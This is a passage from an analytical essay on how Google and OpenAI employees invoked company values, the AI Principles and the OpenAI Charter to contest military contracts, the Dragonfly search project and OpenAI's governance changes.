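There is less proof that anyone used Google's own software in this way. Conger and Cameron reported that the military had been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017, but according to an internal Google timeline, Air Force analysts only started testing Google's technology in June 2018, so the earlier system may have relied on other suppliers. Outsiders could not settle the matter because the Pentagon was still withholding its records on Maven a year after the first reports, and The Intercept (2019) was still asking whether Google's work had really had no lethal purpose. Employees had no way to check Google's assurance either.

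In the other reply, a Google spokesman told the New York Times that most of the signatures predated the company's chance to explain the situation, according to an extract in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. He implied that the signers might have thought differently if they had heard Google's side. But the letter quotes Greene's assurances and rebuts them, so anyone who read it before signing had seen the core of Google's explanation. Google had also been free to explain the contract to its staff since September. In the two months after the spokesman's comment, the number of signatures rose from about 3,100 to more than 4,000, and Firstpost carried a later count of more than 4,600.

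The leaked emails also contradicted Greene on money. Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, not $9 million, and linked the project directly to the Pentagon's plans to move to cloud computing. That probably meant JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. A figure of $250 million a year drew the most attention. The Intercept and others treated it as Google's expected revenue, but Black wrote "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", which could also mean the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme. On either reading, Greene's colleagues had not regarded Maven as a minor experiment.

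### Why Google gave way

The best evidence of management's reasons is what Greene told her staff on 1 June. Three people described the meeting to Gizmodo, whose account is excerpted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had made the decision when it was seeking military work more aggressively. In this account, she conceded that Google had misjudged the harm to the company, but not that Maven had violated the motto or any other value.

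"Backlash" covers several things, and the evidence for each is uneven.

There is strong evidence that press coverage contributed to Google's decision to leave Project Maven. Li had predicted the damage from such coverage six months before the story broke and before any employee protest, so Google's executives feared the headlines independently of the protest. *Clash of cultures?*, a column in the defence trade publication C4ISRNET, argued that Google left partly because its employees "owned the message". However, the effects of the coverage and the protest are hard to separate because reporters learned most of what they knew from employees.

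If the resignations mattered, it was as a warning, since a company of 85,000 can replace a dozen people. Members of Google's AI team told colleagues that they feared for recruitment, and one employee who resigned said, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google" (Gizmodo, quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) describes Google as "hoping to head off a rebellion", which suggests that managers were thinking about the people who might leave next.

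The argument that a tight labour market helped the employees rests mostly on hindsight. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) of *Fortune* interviewed Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven. Laura Nolan said that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened tech workers' influence, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists on which staff used to organise. Her account is plausible, and the protest did begin on one of those lists. But she was a participant looking back after eight years. The reports from 2018 mention worries about recruiting but give no figures showing that it had suffered.

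There is little evidence except timing that the leaked emails caused the retreat. The Intercept published them on 31 May, and Greene made her announcement the next morning. The emails must have hurt her credibility with employees who had heard her say "only $9 million". But at most the leak determined when she made the announcement, because she had promised ethical principles seven weeks earlier, and that same week a spokesperson was already saying that the principles would preclude the use of AI in weapons.

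The contract's small size made it easy to give up. Google could let the 18-month contract expire without breaking an agreement or returning any money. It could also still pursue JEDI, which Greene did not discuss at the meeting. Yet the contract had been just as small in March, when Greene was defending it, so its size can explain why Google gave way on Maven in particular but not why it changed its mind. And if executives saw Maven as a way into much larger deals, they gave up more than the contract's $15 million. A senior defence official had already called Google's internal doubts "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner.

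No report describes a Google executive citing the motto as a reason to drop Maven, so its influence was probably indirect. It gave reporters an easy way to tell the story, and Bloomberg, The Intercept and 9to5Google all mentioned it. It may also have shaped who worked at Google and what they expected of the company. But the company's conduct had encouraged the same expectations, so an engineer who had never heard of the motto could still have been surprised by Maven. Bergen found that for many years Google had typically exited the government contracts of companies it acquired, including the robot maker Boston Dynamics, which had earned more than $150 million from federal contracts over 13 years. Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015.

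On this evidence, Google retreated because the dispute was hurting its reputation and alarming the staff it most needed, over a contract it could drop at little immediate cost. The motto made the damage to its reputation somewhat worse. The retreat fits Hirschman's threat of exit better than Schimmelfennig's entrapment, since Google's managers never had to argue about what their motto meant. The company's values mattered more to the protest's other result, the written rule. The signers campaigned for a clear policy in the name of Google's "core values", which made it awkward for Google to reply with a vague one. Greene accepted their premise that a company like Google ought to have guidelines when she apologized for signing the contract without any.

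### How much standing the staff gained

Quoting the motto and the line about users' trust got employees several answers from management, at town halls and through spokespeople. An answer is the weakest degree of standing. Employees did not get the next degree, a justification based on the text. Greene defended Maven as small, non-offensive and life-saving, and apparently never felt obliged to explain how it was compatible with "Don't be evil". No formal body reviewed the contract at the employees' request, and no outside body had the power to enforce the company's values. Google dropped Maven anyway, which is a clear case of employees winning without much standing.

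The specific prohibitions in the AI Principles could achieve more, but they were narrower than the policy the signers had asked for because they ruled out weapons but not all military work. The organisers understood that the wording was not all that mattered. In their email of 1 June they told signers to keep watching the principles "and their governance mechanisms", and wrote that "we must ensure that we are not cut out of the process".

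Maven itself was an early test of the AI Principles. Around the beginning of March 2019, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, confirmed in a staff email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that Google would not renew the contract. He added that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Google's new internal ethics review had approved the new supplier, and Walker described the handover as consistent with the AI Principles. Even the policy that the signers had drafted might not have stopped this, because it applied to Google and its contractors, and the company taking over Maven was Google's customer.

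## Google's AI Principles as a rule staff could cite, 2018 to 2024

After Project Maven, Google employees could quote a written rule, the AI Principles, instead of a motto. Over the next six years they cited it in objecting to a censored search engine, cloud work for the Pentagon, work for the US border agencies and a contract with the Israeli government. Because Google already had the rule, the disputes were about what it covered and, later, who knew enough to apply it.

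### The text of June 2018

Google began with seven objectives, which said that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with the principles. Most of these are hard to cite against a management decision, but two contain wording that mattered later.

The objective on social benefit was a balancing test. Google would go ahead where the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks. In the same objective, Google promised to make accurate information available while respecting "cultural, social, and legal norms in the countries where we operate". Someone defending a censored search engine for China could have quoted that promise.

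Google's objective on permitted uses listed four things the company would consider: a technology's primary purpose and likely use, how unique it was, the scale of its effects, and Google's part in it, which could range from selling a general-purpose tool to writing custom software for one customer.

Then came the four applications Google would not pursue. An employee who wanted to show that a project broke the weapons clause had to establish three things:

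1. The project uses AI. The whole list is about designing or deploying AI, so plain data storage falls outside it.
2. Google is the one designing or deploying it. A customer who builds a targeting system on rented computers is arguably doing that itself.
3. The technology's "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.

Unlike the surveillance clause, the human rights clause also refers to a technology's "purpose", so it might not cover a product that some customers use to violate rights.

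Directly below the list, Google wrote that it would continue to work with governments and the military in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and that it would look for more such work. Employees who later quoted the weapons clause against military contracts in general left out this passage.

### Who could bring a case

Six months after publishing the principles, Google described three groups it had set up to review projects against them: a responsible innovation team for initial assessments, a panel of senior experts, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. The groups had completed more than 100 reviews. Most projects passed, some with changes, but Google held back a general-purpose facial recognition service that other companies could have built into their own software.

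According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, any team can request advice, and reviewers also look at new research papers and product ideas as they come up. The reviewers identify the relevant principles, weigh benefits and harms, and apply precedents from earlier cases. They then decide whether Google should pursue the application. If it affects several products, the executives decide instead.

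The individual employee's role in the review process is vague. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) states that all employees "are encouraged to engage" with the process. Neither document describes a way for someone outside a project to demand a review, sets a deadline for completing one, or requires anyone to tell the person who raised the concern what the reviewers decided.

Google's cloud division, which was at the centre of most later disputes, ran two reviews. Frey (2020) explained in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* that one covered the division's own AI products and the other covered early-stage deals to build custom AI for customers. Google had already examined its standard products, so the deal reviews could focus on unusual uses. By 2021 four senior executives sat on the deal committee, and all four had to agree.

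This is a sensible way to divide the work, but as Frey describes it, a customer who wants only standard products can buy them without the deal committee asking who the customer is.

The reviews sometimes cost Google business. In 2019, the committee for cloud products considered software for judging whether people are good credit risks, and concluded that it could disadvantage people by gender or race. The committee confirmed this a year later. After the deal committee had also turned down many custom projects of this kind, the division paused all custom AI work on creditworthiness. No one had to organise a petition, because people who knew the product raised the question during the review process, before Google had signed anything.

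Staff elsewhere in the company had less guidance. Frey conceded that the principles "rarely give us direct answers", and that privacy commitments kept Google from disclosing every decision, so an employee could know that precedents existed without being able to look them up. Google also announced an external advisory group in March 2019, but dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees petitioned against one of its members.

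### Dragonfly and the August letter

The AI Principles faced their first big test within two months of publication. In early August 2018, The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a search app that Google was developing for China. It would have blocked searches for phrases such as "human rights" and "student protest" and linked each person's searches to their phone number. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about the app, and managers had warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it. In July, a month after Google published the AI Principles, its head of search had told the engineers to get the app ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed".

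Many employees thought that Dragonfly broke the human rights clause. Two organisers wrote in an email that it "violates our AI principles", according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine*. But the letter they were circulating, which more than 1,400 people signed and which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership* prints in full, did not include that argument. The signers wrote that they were discussing the ethics of Dragonfly elsewhere. They concluded that "the Principles alone are not enough" because Google had gone ahead with the project in secret while the principles were in place.

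They made four demands:

- an ethics review structure that included rank-and-file employees;
- ombudspeople, whom employees would help to select;
- enough openness for employees to make an ethical choice about what they worked on;
- published "ethical test cases", starting with assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and an isolated version of Google's cloud against the AI Principles.

The organisers wrote in their email that opposing one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and assumed employees would find out about each project. They had noticed the main weakness of a named prohibition, which is that employees can compare a contract with the text only if they know the contract exists.

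In a letter to Sundar Pichai, published by Human Rights Watch (2018), human rights groups cited the staff letter as evidence that some employees did not find Google's way of applying its principles meaningful or transparent enough. Google had told the groups that it could not answer questions about Dragonfly because the reports were based on leaks.

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned at the end of August and told The Intercept (2018) that Dragonfly violated the human rights clause, an argument the letter had not made directly. "What are Google's ethical red lines?" he asked. "We already wrote some down, but now we seem to be crossing those." He later told a Senate committee that the project "directly contradicts" the principles, according to MediaPost's *Former Google Scientist Asks Senators For Answers On China Censorship Search Project*.

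Poulson had a good case. He told the senators that a prototype would let Google's Chinese partner look up a person's searches by phone number, which goes well beyond omitting some results. Google's obvious reply would have been that the app was meant to help people in China find information, and that it could only do so if it censored results. *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018) quotes an October letter to human rights groups in which Kent Walker came close to this argument by defending Google's mission of providing "access to information". But Google mostly avoided the question. In August it declined to comment on "speculation about future plans", and later it called the work exploratory.

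As a member of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and human rights groups, Google had also promised to protect users' freedom of expression when governments demand censorship. Members undergo independent assessments overseen by a board that includes human rights advocates. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had been in contact with the coalition about Dragonfly, but the coalition would not discuss their conversations.

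### The November letter

On 27 November, employees posted a second letter, this time in public and under their own names. It began with ten signatures. Morris (2018), in *Google Employees Revolt Against Censored Search Engine for China*, counted 36 that day, and Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product* reported 407 by noon the next day.

The signers demanded that Google cancel Dragonfly but did not mention the AI Principles. Many of them wrote that they had joined Google believing it was "willing to place its values above its profits", and they cited its earlier position on Chinese censorship. Google had launched a censored search engine in China in 2006 and closed it in 2010. After a year that included Maven and Dragonfly, the signers no longer believed that Google would put its values above its profits.

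Google's closure of its Chinese search engine in 2010 was a better precedent for the signers than the five-month-old AI Principles, even though "values" are looser than a written rule. Google had already decided what its values required for a search engine in China, so the signers didn't have to argue about whether a search engine counts as AI or what its purpose was. They were also writing for the public, which knew much more about Google's exit from China than about its ethics reviews. They described management's response to months of protest as unsatisfactory, so they probably had little faith left in the internal process.

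Google's spokesperson replied that the work was exploratory and that the company was "not close to launching a search product in China".

### What stopped Dragonfly

By then the project was already in trouble for another reason. According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), Dragonfly's engineers had been using searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. They looked up the sites these searches would return, checked which ones China's internet filters would block, and compiled a blacklist of thousands of sites.

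Google's procedures required privacy staff to review this kind of analysis, but nobody had told them it was happening. They found out from The Intercept's reporting in August and confronted the executives in charge. After several discussions, Google barred the engineers from using the data. The engineers switched to searches made in Chinese from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, but these differed too much from the original data to give accurate results. Google then moved several groups of engineers to other projects.

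The privacy staff could do what the 1,400 signatories could not because company procedure required their review and Dragonfly depended on the data. But the procedure had failed for more than a year. Yonatan Zunger, the engineer responsible for the project's first privacy review, said that Google's head of operations in China wanted the review to be a formality. Nobody told Zunger when senior leaders finally met to discuss it in June 2017. The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018) reported that other reviewers had approved parts of the code after being falsely told that it involved no user data. They reexamined the code only after the leak.

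Two of The Intercept's sources said the leak and the protests had together forced executives to shelve the launch, at least for a while. But managers had also told staff that the main obstacle was the US trade war with China, because Google needed approval from Beijing. In December Caesar Sengupta, one of the executives leading the project, told the team that management had already felt in July that it couldn't make much progress. That is hard to reconcile with the instruction, also in July, to prepare for a quick launch.

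Congress probably did little to stop work on Dragonfly, since Google had started reassigning engineers before Pichai testified in December 2018. He told members that "right now" Google had no plans to launch it, but he would not rule out a later launch. Employees who distrusted this watched the project's code and counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 over the next two months, although the sources who described this to The Intercept (2019) accepted that people might just be finishing up. Congress got the clearest statement in July 2019, when Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, whether the company had abandoned Dragonfly. "Yes, we have terminated that," Bhatia replied, according to the transcript in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Hawley's office.

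Almost everything known about Dragonfly's last months comes from The Intercept and its mostly anonymous sources. On their account, the privacy team's objection was the immediate cause of the project's end, and the team would not have objected without the leak. The letters helped make a relaunch unattractive. No one has reported an AI Principles review of Dragonfly, and Google never conceded that the app would have broken the principles. One employee told The Intercept, "we're still waiting for a declaration from Google that censorship is unacceptable". The next group of dissenters could cite the project's end as a victory, but they had no ruling on the human rights clause.

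### JEDI: management cites the principles

In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. This time management itself cited the AI Principles, saying the company "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*.

Google set a stricter test than the text of its AI Principles required. It said it could not be sure that JEDI would comply, without claiming that the contract would break a prohibition. Its doubt was reasonable because Pentagon officials expected to use the system as a basis for military technology that did not yet exist. Diane Greene had already acknowledged that Google could not control everything customers did with its products.

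But the second reason Google gave was that it lacked security certifications required for parts of the contract. Firstpost reported that Google had provisional approval to handle government data at a "moderate" level of security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. Google also objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier, and said it would have bid for portions of the contract if several companies had been able to share it. Two days later, Edwards (2018) quoted Aileen Black, a Google executive, as saying the company was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts of that kind.

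So Google stopped pursuing a contract it was poorly placed to win. Data Center Dynamics credited the employees who had protested, and after Maven, fear of another revolt may well have influenced management. But the certification problem would have been serious even without a protest. The principles were at most one of several reasons for withdrawing, and the one that reflected best on Google.

Employees could still cite the announcement. When the Pentagon replaced JEDI with a contract for several suppliers, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, Google wanted to take part. At a staff meeting in November 2021, Pichai read out a question that had received almost 1,000 votes. The person asking it recalled that Google had stayed out of JEDI because of the AI Principles, and asked, "What changed? What is the bid about and why is it ok?"

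According to NBC DFW's *Google's Pursuit of Military Cloud Deal Was Among Top Issues*, Thomas Kurian, Greene's successor as head of the cloud division, replied that Google could contribute in many areas "with no conflict to Google's AI principles", and that no supplier would have to do all the work. He cited existing government projects, such as detecting cancer and maintaining aircraft, and accepted that not every employee would agree.

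Kurian's answer had merit, because Google could choose its tasks under the new contract, which it could not have done under JEDI. But by 2021 he was treating the existence of acceptable uses as a reason to take part, whereas in 2018 Google had treated the possibility of unacceptable ones as a reason to stay out. He did not name any task that Google would refuse. Google won a place on the contract in December 2022, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

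### The border agencies

In August 2019, employees petitioned Google not to provide cloud services to US Customs and Border Protection. The agency was looking for a supplier while activists and politicians were accusing it of abusing migrants and separating children from their families (De Vynck, 2019, *Google Employees Demand That the Company Avoids Working for U.S. Border Agencies*).

The petitioners wanted Google to stand by its AI Principles, but they asked for much more than the Principles promised. According to Truthdig's *Google Employees Protest Proposed Contract With ICE, CBP* (2019), they wanted Google to withhold "any infrastructure, funding, or engineering resources, directly or indirectly" from the border agency CBP, the immigration enforcement agency ICE and the refugee resettlement office until all three stopped violating human rights. "Any infrastructure" includes storage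 and email, which are not AI.

The petition also shifted attention from the product to the customer. The petitioners argued that whoever won the contract would be "facilitating" the agency's abuses. Google had used that word in its weapons clause, for technology that directly facilitates injury, but its human rights clause refers only to a technology's purpose, and mistreating migrants is not the purpose of a cloud platform. The petitioners had a serious moral argument about complicity, but the AI Principles didn't clearly support it.

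More than 900 employees had signed the petition by the end of the week, according to AP (2019). Bids had been due on 1 August, two weeks before the petition appeared, but the signers did not know whether Google had submitted one, and a spokesperson would not tell Business Insider. With Dragonfly, a leak had established what Google was building. In this case the company never confirmed that there was a contract, so it did not have to discuss what its principles meant.

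### Project Nimbus

Under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. Israel's finance ministry said at the outset that the defence establishment would be among the users. In October 2021, more than 90 Google employees and more than 300 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter in the *Guardian* calling on both companies to withdraw from the contract.

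Google's standard reply was that Nimbus was for government ministries using its commercial cloud, and that the ministries had agreed to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Google said the work was not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services".

Google called Nimbus a commercial cloud, suggesting that it was a standard service and not custom AI for an army. But in 2022 The Intercept published training materials showing that the standard service gave Nimbus customers AI tools to detect faces, sort images and track objects. Google could still say that these were general-purpose products. Employees could answer that the weapons clause covered a technology's "implementation" as well as its purpose, and that Google had promised to consider each technology's "likely use". The principles gave some support to both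 sides, and Google decided how to interpret them.

The reference to customer terms substituted an acceptable use policy for the AI Principles, in which Google had stated what it would not do itself. The policy states what customers may not do, and whether it protects anyone depends on Google noticing a breach and acting on it. A lawyer for the Israeli finance ministry said in 2021 that the contract would prevent the companies from cutting off services because of a boycott campaign or refusing to serve particular government bodies.

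The last part of the reply is the vaguest, because work can be "not directed at" weapons and still be available to people who use them. In April 2024, *Time* magazine reported that Israel's defence ministry had its own secure entry point into Google's cloud, and that Google had drafted a contract to bill the ministry more than $1 million for consulting. The report showed that the ministry was a customer, which staff could not have learned from Google's reply, but it did not prove that anyone had used Google's AI to choose targets. Employees held sit-ins that month, and Google dismissed dozens of people.

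The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that before Google signed the contract, company lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had warned that Israel might use the services in connection with human rights violations, including in the West Bank. Protesters had by then spent more than three years raising a concern that Google's own advisers had already put in writing. If employees had been able to read those warnings in 2021, they could have asked why management went ahead anyway, and Google would have found it harder to respond by describing its terms of service.

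### The DeepMind letter

On 16 May 2024, almost 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the AI lab's staff, sent its leaders a letter about military customers. They wrote that any involvement with the military or weapons manufacturers "goes against our mission statement and stated AI Principles", and that their concern was not with any particular conflict. *Time* published the details in August.

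That overstated what the principles ruled out, since Google had explicitly reserved the right to work with militaries. The signers had better support in a promise DeepMind's founders had obtained when Google bought the laboratory in 2014, that its technology would not be used for military or surveillance purposes. By 2024, however, Google was selling DeepMind's technology through its cloud service, so researchers who had never agreed to work for an army could find they were doing so indirectly.

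The letter's demands were more careful. The signers asked leaders to investigate claims that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google's cloud, cut off any such users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a new governance body to prevent them from regaining it. The first demand differed from those of the 2018 Maven protest, when employees knew about the contract and wanted a rule. The signers now had a rule and were asking their employer to find out whether it was being broken and tell them.

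DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, replied at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, restating the principles as they applied to DeepMind. For cloud customers, she pointed instead to Google's terms, which she said were legally binding. Google also told *Time* that it complied with its AI Principles, and repeated its standard reply on Nimbus. One signer called that statement "so specifically unspecific" that it left staff no better informed. Four employees told *Time* in August that they had still received no meaningful response to their demands.

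### Which disputes led to a review or a reversal

| Dispute | What employees cited | Formal review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly, 2018 | The AI Principles in August; values and the 2010 exit from China in November | By privacy staff, under separate rules | Google ended the project |
| JEDI, 2018 | Management cited the AI Principles itself | None that Google described | Google withdrew |
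| JEDI's successor, 2021 | Google's own reason for leaving JEDI | Kurian promised to follow the usual process | A brief justification; Google took part |
| Border agencies, 2019 | The AI Principles and human rights | None reported | No public answer |
| Nimbus, from 2021 | Human rights, and increasingly the AI Principles | Before signing, and kept from staff | Answers; the contract continued |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | The AI Principles and DeepMind's mission | None reported | An answer; none of the three demands met by August |

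There is no evidence that employees obtained a formal review in any of these disputes by quoting the AI Principles. Google reversed course twice. It dropped Dragonfly after an objection under its privacy rules, and it left JEDI for reasons that included both the principles and a lack of certifications. The principles helped most when employees asked about JEDI's successor, because Kurian had to explain how the new contract was compatible with them. Those employees were quoting Google's earlier application of the principles, which was harder to reinterpret than the principles themselves.

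The AI Principles probably achieved more than the public disputes show. The decisions on facial recognition and credit scoring came from reviews that no protester had requested, and Google did not publish all of its decisions. It may have quietly turned down contracts that employees then never had reason to oppose.

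## The OpenAI Charter in staff and alumni letters

Google's employees could quote a list of excluded uses, but nobody outside Google had the power to enforce it. The OpenAI Charter does not exclude any particular customer or product, so it is hard to use to object to a specific contract. But a charity controlled OpenAI, and two state attorneys general could take action against the charity's directors.

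### What each clause offers a dissenter

OpenAI writes in its Charter that it will try to build AGI itself, "but will also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" in making AGI benefit everyone. An employee can cite that sentence to distinguish the mission from the company's success. A decision may be good for OpenAI and bad for the mission, and a manager who treats the two as identical departs from the text.

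Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to avoid enabling harmful uses of AI, says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. If a trustee squanders a child's inheritance, somebody can sue on the child's behalf, but it is not clear who could sue to enforce a duty to humanity. OpenAI also says in this passage that it expects to need "substantial resources", which management can quote to defend almost any fundraising.

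The Charter's "Long-term safety" section contains the stop-and-assist clause, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and help it under certain conditions. An employee who wanted OpenAI to act on the clause would have to show that the other project is value-aligned, safety-conscious, and close to building AGI before OpenAI. OpenAI itself would judge whether these conditions were met. The clause is more useful as a test of the company's structure. A company that owes its shareholders a return can't easily hand its work to a competitor, so anyone who proposes giving shareholders more power has to explain what would happen to that commitment.

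The Charter's "Technical leadership" principle mostly helps management. It commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Managers are likely to quote this to a researcher who wants to delay a model for safety reasons. The "Cooperative orientation" principle commits OpenAI to working actively with other research and policy institutions, and to sharing more safety research while publishing less of its other work.

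According to Index.vn, OpenAI makes commitments for itself in its Charter, while its newer principles, from April 2026, lean towards suggestions for the whole industry.

### From a web page to a contract

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need. OpenAI (2019) announced that the new company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the Charter. All investors and employees would sign agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A large purple box at the start of the paperwork highlighted this commitment. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with the excess going to the nonprofit. Only directors without a financial stake could vote when the investors' interests might conflict with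 the mission.

The company's operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes, gave the mission and the Charter's principles precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". The Charter therefore had some legal force, in three steps:

1. The operating agreement obliged the for-profit company to put the mission and the Charter ahead of profit.
2. The nonprofit's board managed the for-profit company and could make it comply.
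3. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets, could act against the board if it neglected the charity's purpose.

Employees have no role in any of these steps. They had agreed that the Charter came before their own financial interests, which limited what they could demand from the company but gave them no way to enforce the Charter.

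OpenAI also applied the Charter to its staff. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that the company tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to it, and that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, recited it "like scripture", according to The Next Web. It is unclear how managers measured adherence. But having evaluated employees against the Charter, OpenAI can hardly dismiss it as an aspiration when they quote it to management.

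Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, found that the charter had little force on its own. During negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment, he gave Sam Altman, the chief executive, a ranked list of safety demands with the stop-and-assist clause at the top. Altman agreed to preserve the clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, according to an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

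This is Amodei's account, and he now runs a competitor. If it is accurate, he used the clause to get a promise from the chief executive, and a contract with an investor then undermined that promise, although the Charter's text stayed the same.

### November 2023: both sides claim the mission

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. In their announcement, the directors wrote that he had not been consistently candid with them, and that OpenAI's structure existed to advance its mission. Their complaint was about honesty more than any clause of the Charter. Tech Brew describes a memo by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, which begins with a list of Altman's patterns of behaviour, starting with "Lying".

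Within days of Altman's removal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They accused the directors of undermining the company's mission and objected to the board telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

The directors had a basis for that remark in the Charter. It allows for other organisations to fulfil the mission, so OpenAI's survival can't be an absolute requirement. But the directors never showed publicly that Altman's conduct had made the company more of a danger than a help to the mission. Employees could reasonably answer that they had joined to pursue the mission at OpenAI and that the board was about to make this impossible.

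Altman returned after five days. The advocacy group Public Citizen attributed the reversal to commercial pressure, including Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and everyone who worked for him. It added that employees stood to make money from a planned share sale, which his departure had put at risk. Most of the directors who dismissed him left the board, but Adam D'Angelo stayed.

Both sides had quoted the mission, so quoting it can't explain who won. The board had full legal control of the company, but almost all the employees could work elsewhere. Of all the disputes over an AI company's values, this one most clearly supports Hirschman's view of exit, and here the employees' threat to leave defeated the board, whose job was to protect the mission.

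### The departures of 2024

The people who resigned over safety in 2024 made limited use of the Charter. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, wrote when he left in May that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", but he did not cite the Charter. In June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies for anonymous ways to report risks and for an end to agreements that forbid criticism.

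The June letter did not cite the Charter either. Its signers addressed several companies, only one of which had a Charter, and they doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives. They wanted protection for people who speak up, which the Charter does not mention.

OpenAI's restructuring plan gave former employees a better reason to quote its founding texts. Leike said the plan was "not what I signed up for" and that the nonprofit needed to uphold the mission, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

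### The amicus brief of April 2025

Under the plan, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Elon Musk, another co-founder, was already suing to stop the conversion.

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the federal court hearing Musk's case to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed it for them. The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Most had worked on AI safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

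The former employees argued that the Charter and the nonprofit's control were part of the deal when OpenAI recruited them. The Decoder reports that some had turned down offers from competitors such as Google and Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit to keep OpenAI ethical. The group concluded that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort*.

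This was a better argument than Google's employees could make from "Don't be evil", because OpenAI had put the Charter into the documents its recruits signed. That was evidence that OpenAI had made a commitment and that people had relied on it, though not that they had a right to have a court enforce it.

The signers argued that under the restructuring plan, OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to the stop-and-assist clause, which would apply if a careful rival were within two years of building AGI. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's directors could order OpenAI to stop competing with that rival, and investors had agreed in advance to accept the loss. Under the plan, shareholders would control the company and could lose much of their investment if it stopped. The signers thought this would give shareholders an incentive to race ahead, "potentially cutting corners on safety".

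This argument is strong because it does not accuse anyone of bad faith. OpenAI could keep the clause word for word, and Altman could intend to honour it, but the promise would still be less credible because the people in control would have more to lose by keeping it. The best reply is that the promise was not very credible under the old structure either, since Microsoft had reportedly obtained a veto over mergers in 2019 and the board could not replace the chief executive in 2023. But those weaknesses are a reason to strengthen the nonprofit rather than remove its control.

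Todor Markov, one of the twelve, added a three-page declaration about Altman. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their equity. Altman told employees that he had not known about this, but leaked documents then showed his signature. Markov concluded that Altman had lied, and was probably lying about other important matters, including the company's commitment to the Charter. Markov recalled, according to Futurism, that OpenAI presented the Charter as "the foundational document guiding all of our strategic decisions". He had come to see it as a "smokescreen" that attracted idealistic recruits but provided "no real check" on the company.

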